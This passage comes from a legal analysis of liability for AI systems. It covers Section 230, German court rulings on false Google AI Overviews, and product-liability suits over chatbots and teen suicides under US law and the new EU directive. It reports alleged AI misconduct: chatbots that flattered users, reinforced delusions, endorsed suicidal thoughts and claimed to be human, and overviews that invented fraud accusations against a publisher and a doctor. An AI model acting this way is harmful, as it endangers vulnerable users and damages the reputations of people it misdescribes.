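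Goldman is right about the word "shape." Anyone who shortens a letter, puts a headline on it or moves it to the front page shapes it, and Congress passed Section 230 so that websites could edit without becoming liable for everything they left up. If shaping content were enough to end immunity, a website would lose it by correcting the spelling of a libel. The material contribution test is narrower because the service must contribute to what makes the content unlawful. Under that test, the Texas headline could still lose its protection if the headline itself was false.

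The two formulas will usually give the same result for text that a model writes from a short prompt, since the model supplies nearly all the words. They are more likely to differ for a tool that translates, summarises or shortens. A tool that faithfully translates a defamatory post shapes it thoroughly, but the accusation is still the original author's.

In *United States v. EZ Lynk*, decided on 20 August 2025, the federal appeals court in New York extended the concept of material contribution to a company that wrote none of the unlawful content. Drivers use EZ Lynk's system to download "tunes", programs that change how a vehicle's engine runs. Some, known as delete tunes, defeat the emission controls. A lower court had granted EZ Lynk immunity because other companies write the tunes.

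The appeals court reversed that decision. According to the government's complaint, EZ Lynk tested its system with a maker of delete tunes about two years before the 2016 launch and previewed an updated device with it in 2018. The two companies also jointly ran a Facebook group that helped drivers install the tunes. The judges thought it reasonable to infer that EZ Lynk had recruited the makers of delete tunes and encouraged the unlawful aspects of their products.

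Goldman objects that all app stores work with developers to make sure their apps function properly. But publishing one set of technical rules for all developers is different from developing a product alongside the makers of illegal software. The facts of *EZ Lynk* are closer to those of *Grokster*, where a company promoted unlawful use, than to those of *Bouck*, where a tool supplied the words. An AI company with a store of outsiders' custom chatbots should be able to set general standards for them without losing immunity. If it sought out the maker of a bot that undresses people in photographs, *EZ Lynk* would count against it. It would also face the *Bouck* argument, because its own model would be making the pictures.

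### When the claim concerns a feature

A claimant can also avoid Section 230 by complaining about the design of the service rather than anything published on it. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) is the leading example. A Snapchat filter displayed the user's speed on a photograph or video. In 2017, three young men in Wisconsin drove at up to 123 miles an hour and died when their car hit a tree. One of them had opened Snapchat shortly before the crash to record their speed. Their parents alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for going more than 100 miles an hour.

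The appeals court that had decided *Roommates.com* let the parents' claim proceed. They were suing Snap as a manufacturer with a duty to design a reasonably safe product, and Snap could have met that duty without removing or changing any messages. The court did not decide whether the filter was defective.

The highest court of Massachusetts took a similar approach in *Commonwealth v. Meta* on 10 April 2026. The state alleges that Instagram's features exploit children's vulnerability to addiction and that Meta exaggerated how well it kept young children out. The court rejected Meta's argument that deciding how, when, for how long and to whom to show posts is what a publisher does. As Crowell explains, the judges understood Section 230 as a rule about publishers' traditional liability for other people's words. The state's complaint was about features that are allegedly addictive whatever the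 posts contain.

A Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the features caused harm, a question neither court had to answer. A young woman known in court as K.G.M. had used YouTube and Instagram since childhood and blamed their design for her poor mental health. In March 2026, the jury found Google's YouTube and Meta liable. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70% of the total and YouTube 30%.

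### The defence of feeds as publishing

The companies have a serious argument that the harm comes partly from the posts, since an endless feed with nothing interesting in it would not keep a teenager awake. Newspaper editors also decide what goes on the front page and what goes in the next edition, and nobody doubts that this is publishing. If claimants can relabel such decisions as product features, they can get around Section 230 by wording their complaints carefully.

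Some American judges have treated algorithms that match posts to a user's interests, and rules that let users stay anonymous, as publishing decisions that are fully immune under Section 230. State AGs (2025), the appeal brief of the attorneys general who are suing Meta in federal court, reports that the trial judge relied on Section 230 to dismiss parts of their claims. In *Amy v. Apple*, victims of child sexual abuse argued that Apple's devices and storage were defective because the company had not installed a tool for detecting known images of the abuse. The court saw Section 230 as a problem for their claims and noted that it had already rejected the same arguments in an earlier case against Apple.

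Under the reasoning in *Lemmon*, a judge can separate these cases by asking whether the company could do what the claimant demands without looking at what users post. Snap could remove a speedometer and Instagram could stop sending notifications at night without reading anybody's messages, but Apple could not detect abuse images without examining what people stored. The test doesn't settle every case, because a recommendation algorithm both measures the user's behaviour and chooses among posts. This is why claims about notifications tend to be stronger than claims about recommendations.

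The question matters less for an ordinary chatbot, because a claimant can avoid Section 230 by arguing either that the company's model generated the harmful answer or that the company designed the product badly. In either case, no third party supplied the words. The early dispute in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a chatbot and a teenager's suicide, was therefore about free speech and product law. Section 230 is more useful to AI companies when their systems retrieve and repeat what other people have written, as search engines do.

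### Europe's exemption for hosts

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives hosting services a conditional exemption from liability rather than a general immunity like Section 230's. A hosting service stores information that a user provided, at the user's request. It is not liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it removes the content quickly once it finds out. In claims for damages, it also loses the exemption if it was aware of facts that made the illegality apparent. An American website can ignore a complaint about a defamatory post and keep its immunity, but a European host that ignores a justified complaint loses its exemption.

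Article 6 leaves courts free to order a host to end an infringement. In Germany, judge-made law limits such orders. A *direct interferer*, who caused the violation, must stop it even if they were not at fault. An *indirect interferer*, who only contributed to it, must act once they have breached a duty to check. In 2018, the Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine has this duty only after someone points out an obvious violation, since it cannot investigate every page it links to. Google wanted the same rule applied to its AI Overviews.

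### The publisher that Google called a scam

In January 2026, someone searched Google for "Verlagshaus24", the online shop of a Munich publishing house, together with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the company as known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps, paid articles that customers could not open and frequent name changes to cover the company's tracks, and it advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. After a second search six days later, the overview also mentioned invoices for "Premium Gold" packages following phone calls that customers could not remember.

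The system had confused the publisher with other companies. The publisher and its subsidiary complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so they used its online form. More than three weeks after the complaint, Google asked for further information.

On 28 May, LG München I (2026) granted most of the injunction the plaintiffs wanted. The judges held Google liable as a direct interferer because the overview was Google's own content. This basis for liability was unusual, although the falsehood itself was ordinary, as Vetrugno (2026) remarks in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. PPC Land identifies three arguments behind the court's conclusion.

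Google's overview answered the question with a yes, sorted the allegations under headings and gave advice. The linked pages had none of this structure. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms.

The judges gave most weight to the claims Google's system had invented. None of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies or accused it of changing names. The first source Google listed, a law firm's warning, did not mention the publisher.

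The judges also worried that the victims would have nobody to sue. An action against the operators of the linked websites would fail because they had not made the false statements. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, it could ignore any falsehood that took some effort to check, and the publisher would have no remedy.

Google therefore could not rely on Article 6, because it was doing more than hosting. It could not rely on the special rule for search engines either. The judges also thought that rule unsuitable because people need links to find their way around the internet but can manage without a written summary, and because Google can compare its summary with the pages it cites, even though it cannot investigate every website.

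The judges left open whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains about it, because the publisher had already complained twice. They also ordered Google to stop but did not award damages. A company that corrected its overviews promptly could still argue that it owes nothing for the period before it heard of the error.

### Why readers did not have to check

At the hearing, Google tried to shift part of the responsibility to users by arguing that sensible users know AI can be wrong and can follow the links. The judges accepted that users could check, but held that being able to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever makes it.

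The judges relied on German press law, which protects people against false headlines even if the article inside the newspaper corrects them, since many people read only the front page. An AI Overview is also complete in itself, and this one gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to look further. The judges added that Google's argument undermined its own product, because there would be little point in a summary if everyone had to open all the links to verify it.

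The reasoning is convincing for the victim's claim. The publisher loses a customer who believes the overview, even if a more careful person would have clicked through to the sources. The reasoning would be less convincing if the user sued, because a person who acts on a two-line summary in an important matter, with the sources next to it, may well bear part of the blame.

Google also said that its system had since changed and no longer produced the text. The judges still considered the order necessary because the algorithm might produce something similar again. Deleting a newspaper article removes the statement, but Google generates a new AI Overview for each search, so removing one version doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct.

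### Perfume imitations in Berlin

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026) rejected a request from a distributor of branded perfumes for an injunction against the same feature. When people asked Google for cheaper scents that smelled like a particular brand, the AI Overview and the chat-like AI Mode named some and linked to the sellers. The distributor argued that Google was using its trade marks to advertise imitations.

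The Berlin judges applied the same European test of control as the High Court in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. They also required that the company use the mark in its own commercial communication. In their view, a reasonably attentive user sees the overview as a new format for search results, and Google had no determining influence on the content, because the answer depended on what others had published and how well that material matched the question. The paid advertisements for imitations that sometimes appeared above the overview did not change their view.

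Unlike the watermarks in *Getty*, the perfume marks came from websites that compared the products, and in many of the searches the user had typed the brand name. The replacement test from the copyright cases supports the same conclusion. Another search engine with a competent summariser would probably have listed much the same imitations, but it might not have invented links between the Munich publisher and fraudulent companies.

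### Whether the two rulings can stand together

SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the decisions are not necessarily contradictory. Both courts asked whether the output looked like a search result or like the company's own statement. The Berlin text stayed largely within what the linked pages said, while the Munich text went beyond them and included judgments and advice. The legal questions also differed, because a company can make a statement of its own without using a trade mark to promote its goods.

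The results are compatible, but parts of the reasoning conflict. The Munich judges attributed the overview to Google because only Google can influence the algorithm. The Berlin judges thought that the algorithm gave Google no determining influence over the answer. They also said that users do not expect Google to create its own content, and would not even if the AI did not refer to its sources. That is hard to reconcile with the Munich judges' view that readers can take the overview as a complete answer.

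The Munich reasoning is stronger on this point. Google chooses how the system selects pages, how closely it must keep to them and whether anything checks the result, even though it doesn't choose each answer. The Berlin statement about influence is reasonable for an accurate summary, but not for an overview that falsely described an imitation as the brand's own product, because no other website would have supplied that claim.

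The Berlin applicant also told the court that it was not complaining about a failure to act after a warning, so the judges did not consider whether Google should have responded to one.

A third court, the regional court in Aachen, followed Munich in an order of 24 September 2026 (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). Google's AI Mode had told people who searched for a doctor's name that he had been suspended and convicted, but the events concerned another former professor. The doctor complained on the day he found out, and Google declined to act. The judges noted that Google could have put his objections to its own AI, which would have shown that the statements were false. In September 2025, a court in Frankfurt had accepted that a false overview could be unlawful, but the overview in that case was not false.

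Google said in June that it would appeal against the Munich judgment, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). The appeal could go no higher than the Munich Higher Regional Court, because German law does not allow appeals to the Federal Court of Justice over interim injunctions. To get a ruling from the Federal Court of Justice, one of the parties would have to bring ordinary proceedings. Until one does, a company that finds a false overview about itself has a good reason to sue in Munich. It should also keep a screenshot, since the next search may produce a different text.

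## When a design choice makes the system a defective product

When a child dies after months of talking to a chatbot, the family usually claims that the company built a dangerous product. Courts have handled such claims about cars, machines and medicines for decades. The family must show a *design defect*, a flaw in the product's plan that makes every unit unreasonably dangerous. A manufacturing defect affects only some units, such as one cracked bottle from a sound production line.

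The same chatbot model can answer a message safely on Monday and dangerously on Tuesday, which seems to blur this distinction. The risk of a dangerous answer is still part of the design, because the developer chose to let the model vary its answers and everyone who sends that message faces the same risk.

### Two tests for a bad design

Under the *consumer expectations* test, a design is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. If a kettle's handle comes off when someone lifts it full, jurors can tell that something is wrong without an engineer's help.

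The consumer expectations test works badly when consumers have no particular expectations. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), a collision drove a Camaro's front wheel backwards into the floor, which crushed the driver's ankles. California's Supreme Court held that people don't know from everyday experience how a wheel assembly should behave in such a crash, so the jury should have used the *risk-utility* test, which compares the danger of a design with its benefits.

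The risk-utility test usually depends on whether a reasonable alternative design existed. In the American Law Institute's 1998 version, the claimant must show that a feasible alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Roughly, the design is defective if the harm the alternative would prevent outweighs its added expense and any loss of usefulness.

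States differ on who must prove this. California lets a claimant use either test. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court kept the consumer expectations test in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and refused to make claimants prove an alternative design. Because the best-known chatbot cases come from these two states, the families in them may not have to prove an alternative design, but a jury will still want to hear what the company should have done.

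It isn't obvious which test suits a chatbot. Parents probably expect that an app rated for twelve-year-olds will not carry on a romance with a child who has mentioned suicide. But few people have settled expectations about how a model should respond to delusions that worsen over several thousand messages. On that kind of claim, a developer would cite *Soule* and ask the court to apply the risk-utility test.

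### A companion chatbot that never interrupts

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot, which plays a friend or partner in long conversations. It never breaks off the role-play, even when a user writes about self-harm. A sixteen-year-old user dies by suicide, and the parents sue.

The parents first need to establish what the product was at the time, using the complete conversations, the model version and the safety rules then in force. The company holds most of this evidence, but American procedure lets the parents demand it before trial.

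Next, they should specify the interruption they have in mind. The chatbot could show a crisis line and continue, drop its character and speak plainly, suspend the role-play for a day, or alert a parent. Each option has different drawbacks. A sudden lockout might leave a distressed teenager feeling abandoned, an objection the company would certainly raise. A rival chatbot that already handles the same test conversation safely would be good evidence that an alternative was feasible.

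The company's later improvements could also be evidence. Federal courts don't let a claimant use a later fix to prove a defect, because that might discourage companies from making fixes. They may admit the fix to show that it was feasible if the company disputes this. California's courts don't apply the restriction to strict liability claims. If the company adds an interruption after the death, the parents could therefore use it in a California state court to support a strict liability claim, but not to prove negligence.

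The weighing could then go as follows, with invented figures. Each year, the interruption would correctly identify 1,600 teenagers in a suicidal crisis and reduce deaths among them from 20 to 12. Engineering and staff would cost $4 million a year. The system would also wrongly interrupt 300,000 harmless conversations, which adds $1.5 million if the user's annoyance is valued at $5 each time. The total is $5.5 million to prevent eight deaths, or about $690,000 each. American government agencies routinely accept costs of more than $10 million to prevent one death, so leaving out the interruption looks indefensible.

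The result depends heavily on how well the interruption works. If it prevented one death every two and a half years instead of eight a year, the cost per death prevented would be $13.75 million, and the company would have a respectable defence. There may be no good data on this. If so, the rule in *Barker* greatly helps the parents, because the company must prove that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks, and it loses if the evidence is inconclusive.

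Even on the more favourable figures, the parents would struggle to prove causation. The interruption would have saved eight of the 20 teenagers, or 40%, so any given teenager would more likely than not have died anyway. Even if the design is clearly defective, the statistics alone do not prove that the defect caused this death. The parents need evidence about their own child, such as an earlier occasion when the teenager accepted help, or a message asking the chatbot whether to tell someone. They also need experts who can separate the chatbot's influence from that of illness, bullying or trouble at home.

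The company would also argue that suicide is the person's own act and breaks the chain of causation. Many American courts accept this unless the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide, as a hospital has towards a patient in its custody. The parents would answer that the interruption was necessary precisely to prevent a death like this one.

### What the judge decided in Garcia

In April 2023, Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, began using Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters. He mostly talked with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a character had replied affectionately to his messages. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

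She complained about what the characters had said, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. She also complained about the way the company had built the app:

- It did not confirm users' ages, although its store rating made it available to children of twelve.
- It had no mechanism for reporting problems, and users could not exclude indecent content.
- Its characters imitated people. They stuttered, wrote "Uhm", displayed the dots that indicate typing and often insisted that they were real.

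Character Technologies answered that the app was a service. It also argued that strict liability covers tangible goods and not software, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. Some precedent supported the company, because courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. One court had rejected a product liability claim from a mother who said a video game had inspired a player to stab her son.

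In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (21 May 2025), Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. She relied partly on a Florida ruling about Lyft's app, which had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. The Florida court treated the app as a product because the injured person's claim concerned a defect in the app and not any idea it expressed. Conway held that Character.AI is likewise a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were only possible because of the alleged design defects.

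Google had not published the app, but a company that makes a component can be liable for the finished product. Under Florida law, the company is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the company took a substantial part in integrating the component into the design and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that the founders had first built the underlying model at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised processors. Conway said that the startup's use of technology similar to what Google had made public would not be enough. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology along with cloud services, and these allegations were enough for the claim to proceed.

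This reasoning could worry cloud providers, because most large models need processors that someone has to supply. A company that rents computers to a chatbot developer doesn't obviously help to design the chatbot. But the allegations before Conway went beyond renting computers. They included claims that Google's own employees had researched the dangers of such models and that Google had denied the founders' request to release an earlier one. For the same reasons, she let a claim proceed that Google had knowingly assisted the startup. In a statement to Law360 (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*), Google denied having created, designed or managed the app.

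The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims because users have a right to receive the characters' speech. Conway agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, much as a beer seller once challenged a law on behalf of the young men it could not serve. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech, because the defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a model express anything. After hearing evidence, she could still have decided that the output was protected speech.

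Conway dismissed only Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. She let the negligence claim continue because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes that she also refused to let the defendants appeal early. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

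So nobody decided whether the app was defective. The order never applied the consumer expectations test or the risk-utility test, and no jury considered whether an age check or characters that seemed less human would have saved Sewell's life. That question could have been hard, because in his last messages he wrote about coming home to the character and did not mention death. A filter that searched each message for the word "suicide" would have missed them, but one that also considered his earlier conversations might have caught them.

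Lawyers disagree about what the order settled. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. Conway's wording is firmer, but she was ruling on allegations, and a trial could have shown that the harm came from the content. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, thinks such early victories may give claimants false hope, but he also thinks claimants' lawyers could overrun the AI industry.

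### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

The largest test is now in San Francisco. A judge there granted a petition on 3 February 2026 to coordinate 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By December there were 33. The coordinated cases, numbered JCCP 5431, are titled *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, but the title is not a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. Of the eight cases described in the lawyers' motion, The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five as wrongful death claims, over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

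The claimants say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and in some cases told people how to harm themselves. They blame OpenAI's design choices, alleging that it made the chatbot too ready to agree with users, left out safety features and rushed its testing. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that the system failed to disengage and that features meant to keep users talking conflicted with its safety rules. They rely on consumer expectations, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), which also warns that courts have typically treated software as a service.

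OpenAI makes that argument too. It doesn't give users a copy of the system, which it runs and changes itself. It can also cite *Social Media Cases* (2023), in which Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles Superior Court rejected the product liability claims against several social media platforms but let negligence claims continue. A month later, a federal judge in California decided that some features of such platforms can be products. Neither of these rulings binds the San Francisco judge, and *Garcia* doesn't either.

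Judged by the purpose of strict liability, the families have the better argument. OpenAI sells the same system to hundreds of millions of people who cannot inspect it, and it can spread the cost of an injury over all of them, whereas a dentist or a hairdresser exercises judgment for one client at a time. ChatGPT does adapt to each user, but it does so automatically, through a process OpenAI designed in advance.

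OpenAI may not gain much if it wins this argument, because the families have also sued for negligence, which covers services. The K.G.M. jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, which did not require deciding whether their features were products. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* still urges California to recognise them as products. That recognition would let claimants rely on consumer expectations, make the company prove that its design was worth the risk, and allow evidence of later safety improvements. These changes would help claimants, but a family with strong evidence of a careless design could win without them.

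Judge Ethan Schulman, who oversees the coordinated cases, had not decided the question by 1 December, when The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) still described it as central. His rulings so far have been about organisation. In August he appointed the claimants' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No court has ruled on defect or causation in these cases.

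A separate federal case concerns a victim who wasn't the user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, and his estate alleges that ChatGPT's design fed his delusions. Courthouse News reported that a judge refused to halt the case in favour of a similar one in state court, a ruling that didn't decide whether the claim is sound. Strict liability can protect bystanders as well as buyers, so claimants who never used ChatGPT aren't necessarily barred from suing under it.

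*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed coordinated but separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October, many with claims similar to those Meta had recently settled.

### Whether a chatbot has a design apart from its words

Conway's distinction between design and content works well for Lyft, because the app's alerts may distract a driver whatever they say, and an engineer can change how they appear without changing the words. The distinction is harder to apply to a language model, where every sentence comes from weights the developer trained. If a claim is about design whenever the design caused the output, every claim qualifies, even one about a political opinion that offended somebody. But treating every claim about harmful words as a content claim would defeat nearly all claims against chatbots, because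 they produce little besides words.

One approach, described in Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), is for courts to look at each feature separately and ask whether it works like a product component, a safety mechanism or a control system. Age checks and limits on session length plainly do. This approach covers the features around the model but not the model's own behaviour, which is what most of the families suing over ChatGPT complain about.

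Older cases about books offer another answer. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which courts had treated as products because pilots use them as a tool, like a compass. On this view, a chatbot that calculates insulin doses resembles a chart and one that writes ghost stories resembles a book. But one system can do both, sometimes in the same conversation, and a companion chatbot is hard to place in either group.

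A more promising approach is to look at what the system does across many conversations. Suppose testers give a chatbot 500 false beliefs on unrelated subjects, from a flat earth to a plot by the neighbours, and it endorses most of them after the testers repeat them a few times. These conversations have only the chatbot's tendency to agree in common. The developer can reduce that tendency through training without forbidding the model to discuss any subject. A claim about the tendency is therefore a claim about design, even though each instance of it consists of words.

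The table applies this approach to the kinds of allegations families have made.

| Allegation | What the developer would change | Design or content |
|---|---|---|
| The app doesn't check ages | Sign-up | Design |
| Characters pretend to be human | Mannerisms and answers about what they are | Mostly design |
| The chatbot agrees with any belief | Training and tuning | Design, if tests show it across subjects |
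| The chatbot carries on after a user mentions suicide | An interruption | Design, although the system must read the messages |
| The chatbot introduced bleak ideas | Which ideas it may raise | Mostly content |

A single lawsuit can challenge both the ideas a chatbot expressed and its lack of safeguards. The Lebanese family that joined the San Francisco cases alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor and made dark statements about life to their 15-year-old son, whose interest in philosophy had begun with a book about Marcus Aurelius. A court should hesitate to treat Stoic ideas as a product defect. The family also alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone when he asked whether he should kill himself, a complaint that would apply whatever the topic of the conversation.

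Developers can reasonably object that a design defect is hard to prove. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) raises the difficulty that nobody can trace an output to specific programming, which makes it hard to show which alternative design would have prevented it. This is a serious obstacle if the claimant argues that the developer should have used different training data. It is a much smaller one if the claimant argues for a safeguard outside the model that interrupts the conversation. An expert can test the same conversation with and without that safeguard, so the claimant doesn't have to explain the model's weights.

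Developers can also say that this approach only disguises the regulation of speech. A novelist may tend to write gloomy books, and nobody would let a reader sue over the gloom by calling it a design. The comparison has some force for a chatbot that writes fiction on request. But a rule that required a model to stop agreeing with everyone, or to mention a crisis line, would not restrict the views it could express. If a claimant demands more than that, the First Amendment is a better basis for rejecting the claim than a strained definition of "product", because a judge can then openly consider what speech the remedy would suppress.

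### Europe's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, settles the argument there over whether software is a product or a service by defining it as a product. The directive covers AI systems whether they run on the buyer's device or over the internet, and it makes manufacturers liable for defective products even when they are not at fault. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

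Member states must apply the directive through national legislation from 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet approved a bill for a new Product Liability Act in December 2025. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive directly against a private company, though judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. If a developer keeps changing a chatbot, there could be disputes about which rules apply, because a substantial update can count as a new product.

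A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer expectations test, but the judge asks what the public may fairly demand and not what a typical buyer happened to think. The directive lists circumstances to consider, and several suit AI:

- *Reasonably foreseeable use.* If a company knows that lonely teenagers use its homework assistant as a friend, it can't judge safety by homework alone.
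- *Continued learning.* The court considers how the product's ability to learn or acquire new features after release affects its safety.
- *Control after release.* If the manufacturer can still update the product, the court looks at its safety when it left the manufacturer's control, which for a hosted chatbot may be the day of the harm.
- *The needs of the intended users.* A companion for children must be safer than a tool for programmers.

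A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists. Showing that another model did better in a comparison would therefore not be enough to prove a defect, though it could help to show what safety people are entitled to expect. The manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed this defence. Developers have known for years that models can be sycophantic or invent facts, so the defence would probably fail for those faults.

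More than one company can be liable. If a firm builds a tutoring app on another company's model and a defect in the model injures a student, the student can claim from both companies, because the model is a component of the app. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. If a startup downloads a general model, retrains it as a romantic companion, removes its refusals and supplies the result, the startup is liable for it unless it proves that the defect lay in a part it had not affected. That will be hard to prove, because retraining can change the whole model.

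The directive makes proof easier in several ways. A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This will make the largest difference in countries such as Germany, where parties have far weaker rights to see each other's documents than in the United States. The court must then presume a defect if:

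1. the company fails to disclose the evidence,
2. the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or
3. an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm.

The court also presumes causation if the product is defective and the harm is of a kind such a defect typically causes. In very complex cases, if the claimant would face excessive difficulties in proving a defect or the causal link even after disclosure, the court presumes it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

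This would make the case much easier for the parents in the earlier example. They could obtain the conversations and safety tests, and if the company had not built in an interruption and could not explain why, they might need little more to prove a defect. The 40% figure would be a smaller problem, because a court would probably regard a teenager's suicide as typical of the defect and presume that the defect caused it. The company could still try to rebut that presumption with the same statistics.

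In Europe, the directive's preamble says that information is not a product and gives the content of e-books as an example. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held that bad advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction.

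If a chatbot gave the same advice, its developer would cite this case. The claimant would reply that the newspaper only carried a columnist's words, while a chatbot is software made to produce answers. The claimant's view fits the directive better, since covering AI systems would achieve little if their output could never make them defective. But no court has decided the point, and a chatbot that gives one wrong answer in a million might still be as safe as people are entitled to expect.

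### Losses the directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm. It covers death, physical injury and medically recognised damage to mental health. It also covers damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work, and the loss of data, except data used for professional purposes. It does not cover purely financial loss, invasion of privacy or discrimination.

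Most of the people and companies in the European disputes discussed so far would therefore get nothing from it. The songwriters lost control of their lyrics, and the Munich publisher lost its good name. A woman shown in a fake nude image could claim for a recognised psychological injury, but not for humiliation or the violation of her privacy alone. They all need another basis for their claims, usually in national law.

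In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help such claimants with claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company had breached a relevant duty and its fault had probably influenced the output, a court could also have presumed that the fault caused the output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

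Suppose a faulty credit-scoring system wrongly labels a self-employed plumber a defaulter, and a bank refuses her the loan she needed to keep her business going. The Product Liability Directive doesn't cover her loss because it is purely financial. Data protection law may give her access to some information and perhaps compensation. Otherwise she must prove fault and causation under her own country's law, without the disclosure order or the presumption of causation that the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have offered.

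The proposal would have made it easier to prove claims that national law already recognised. Some losses would still not have been recoverable, because some countries allow very few claims for purely financial loss caused by carelessness. But AI claims often fail for lack of evidence, and access to evidence in Europe is now uneven. A parent whose child is injured can make a developer disclose its files, but a business ruined by the same model may not learn why the model went wrong.

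## How the user's misuse, changes and contract terms shift the loss back

Even if a chatbot's design is defective, its developer may avoid paying some or all of the damages by arguing that the user misused the system, caused the harm deliberately, altered the model, or accepted terms that limit what the developer owes. These arguments are strongest when the user is also the victim.

### Misuse that a manufacturer should expect

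American courts generally expect manufacturers to allow for misuse they could have foreseen. In *LeBouef v. Goodyear* (1980), a drunk driver crashed a Mercury Cougar at more than 100 miles an hour after the tread came off a tyre. Goodyear had tested the tyres only up to 85. A federal appeals court held Ford, which made the car, liable for not warning buyers, because a company that sells a car for its performance should expect some people to drive it too fast.

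Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it and it should count as the sole cause of the harm. Less extreme carelessness by the victim only reduces the damages.

The preamble to the EU's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), similarly counts misuse as foreseeable use if it is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. However, another passage refers to "lawful and readily predictable" behaviour, which a developer could cite against a user who got past a safeguard to commit a crime.

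OpenAI raised misuse as a defense in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the coordinated cases in San Francisco. Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims for defective design and failure to warn.

*OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager’s suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot* (Davies, 2025) reports that OpenAI's answer in November 2025 blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI said he should not have used ChatGPT without a parent's consent or bypassed its protections. According to TechSpot, it also cited terms that prohibit users from seeking advice about suicide and tell them not to rely on the output as their only source of facts.

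"Unforeseeable" is the least convincing word in that list, because OpenAI's terms banned the use and the company had clearly thought of it. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (Claims Journal, 2025) reports OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. That figure is evidence that OpenAI took some care. But if the software detected a crisis that often, his parents can ask why OpenAI had not designed it to stop the conversation.

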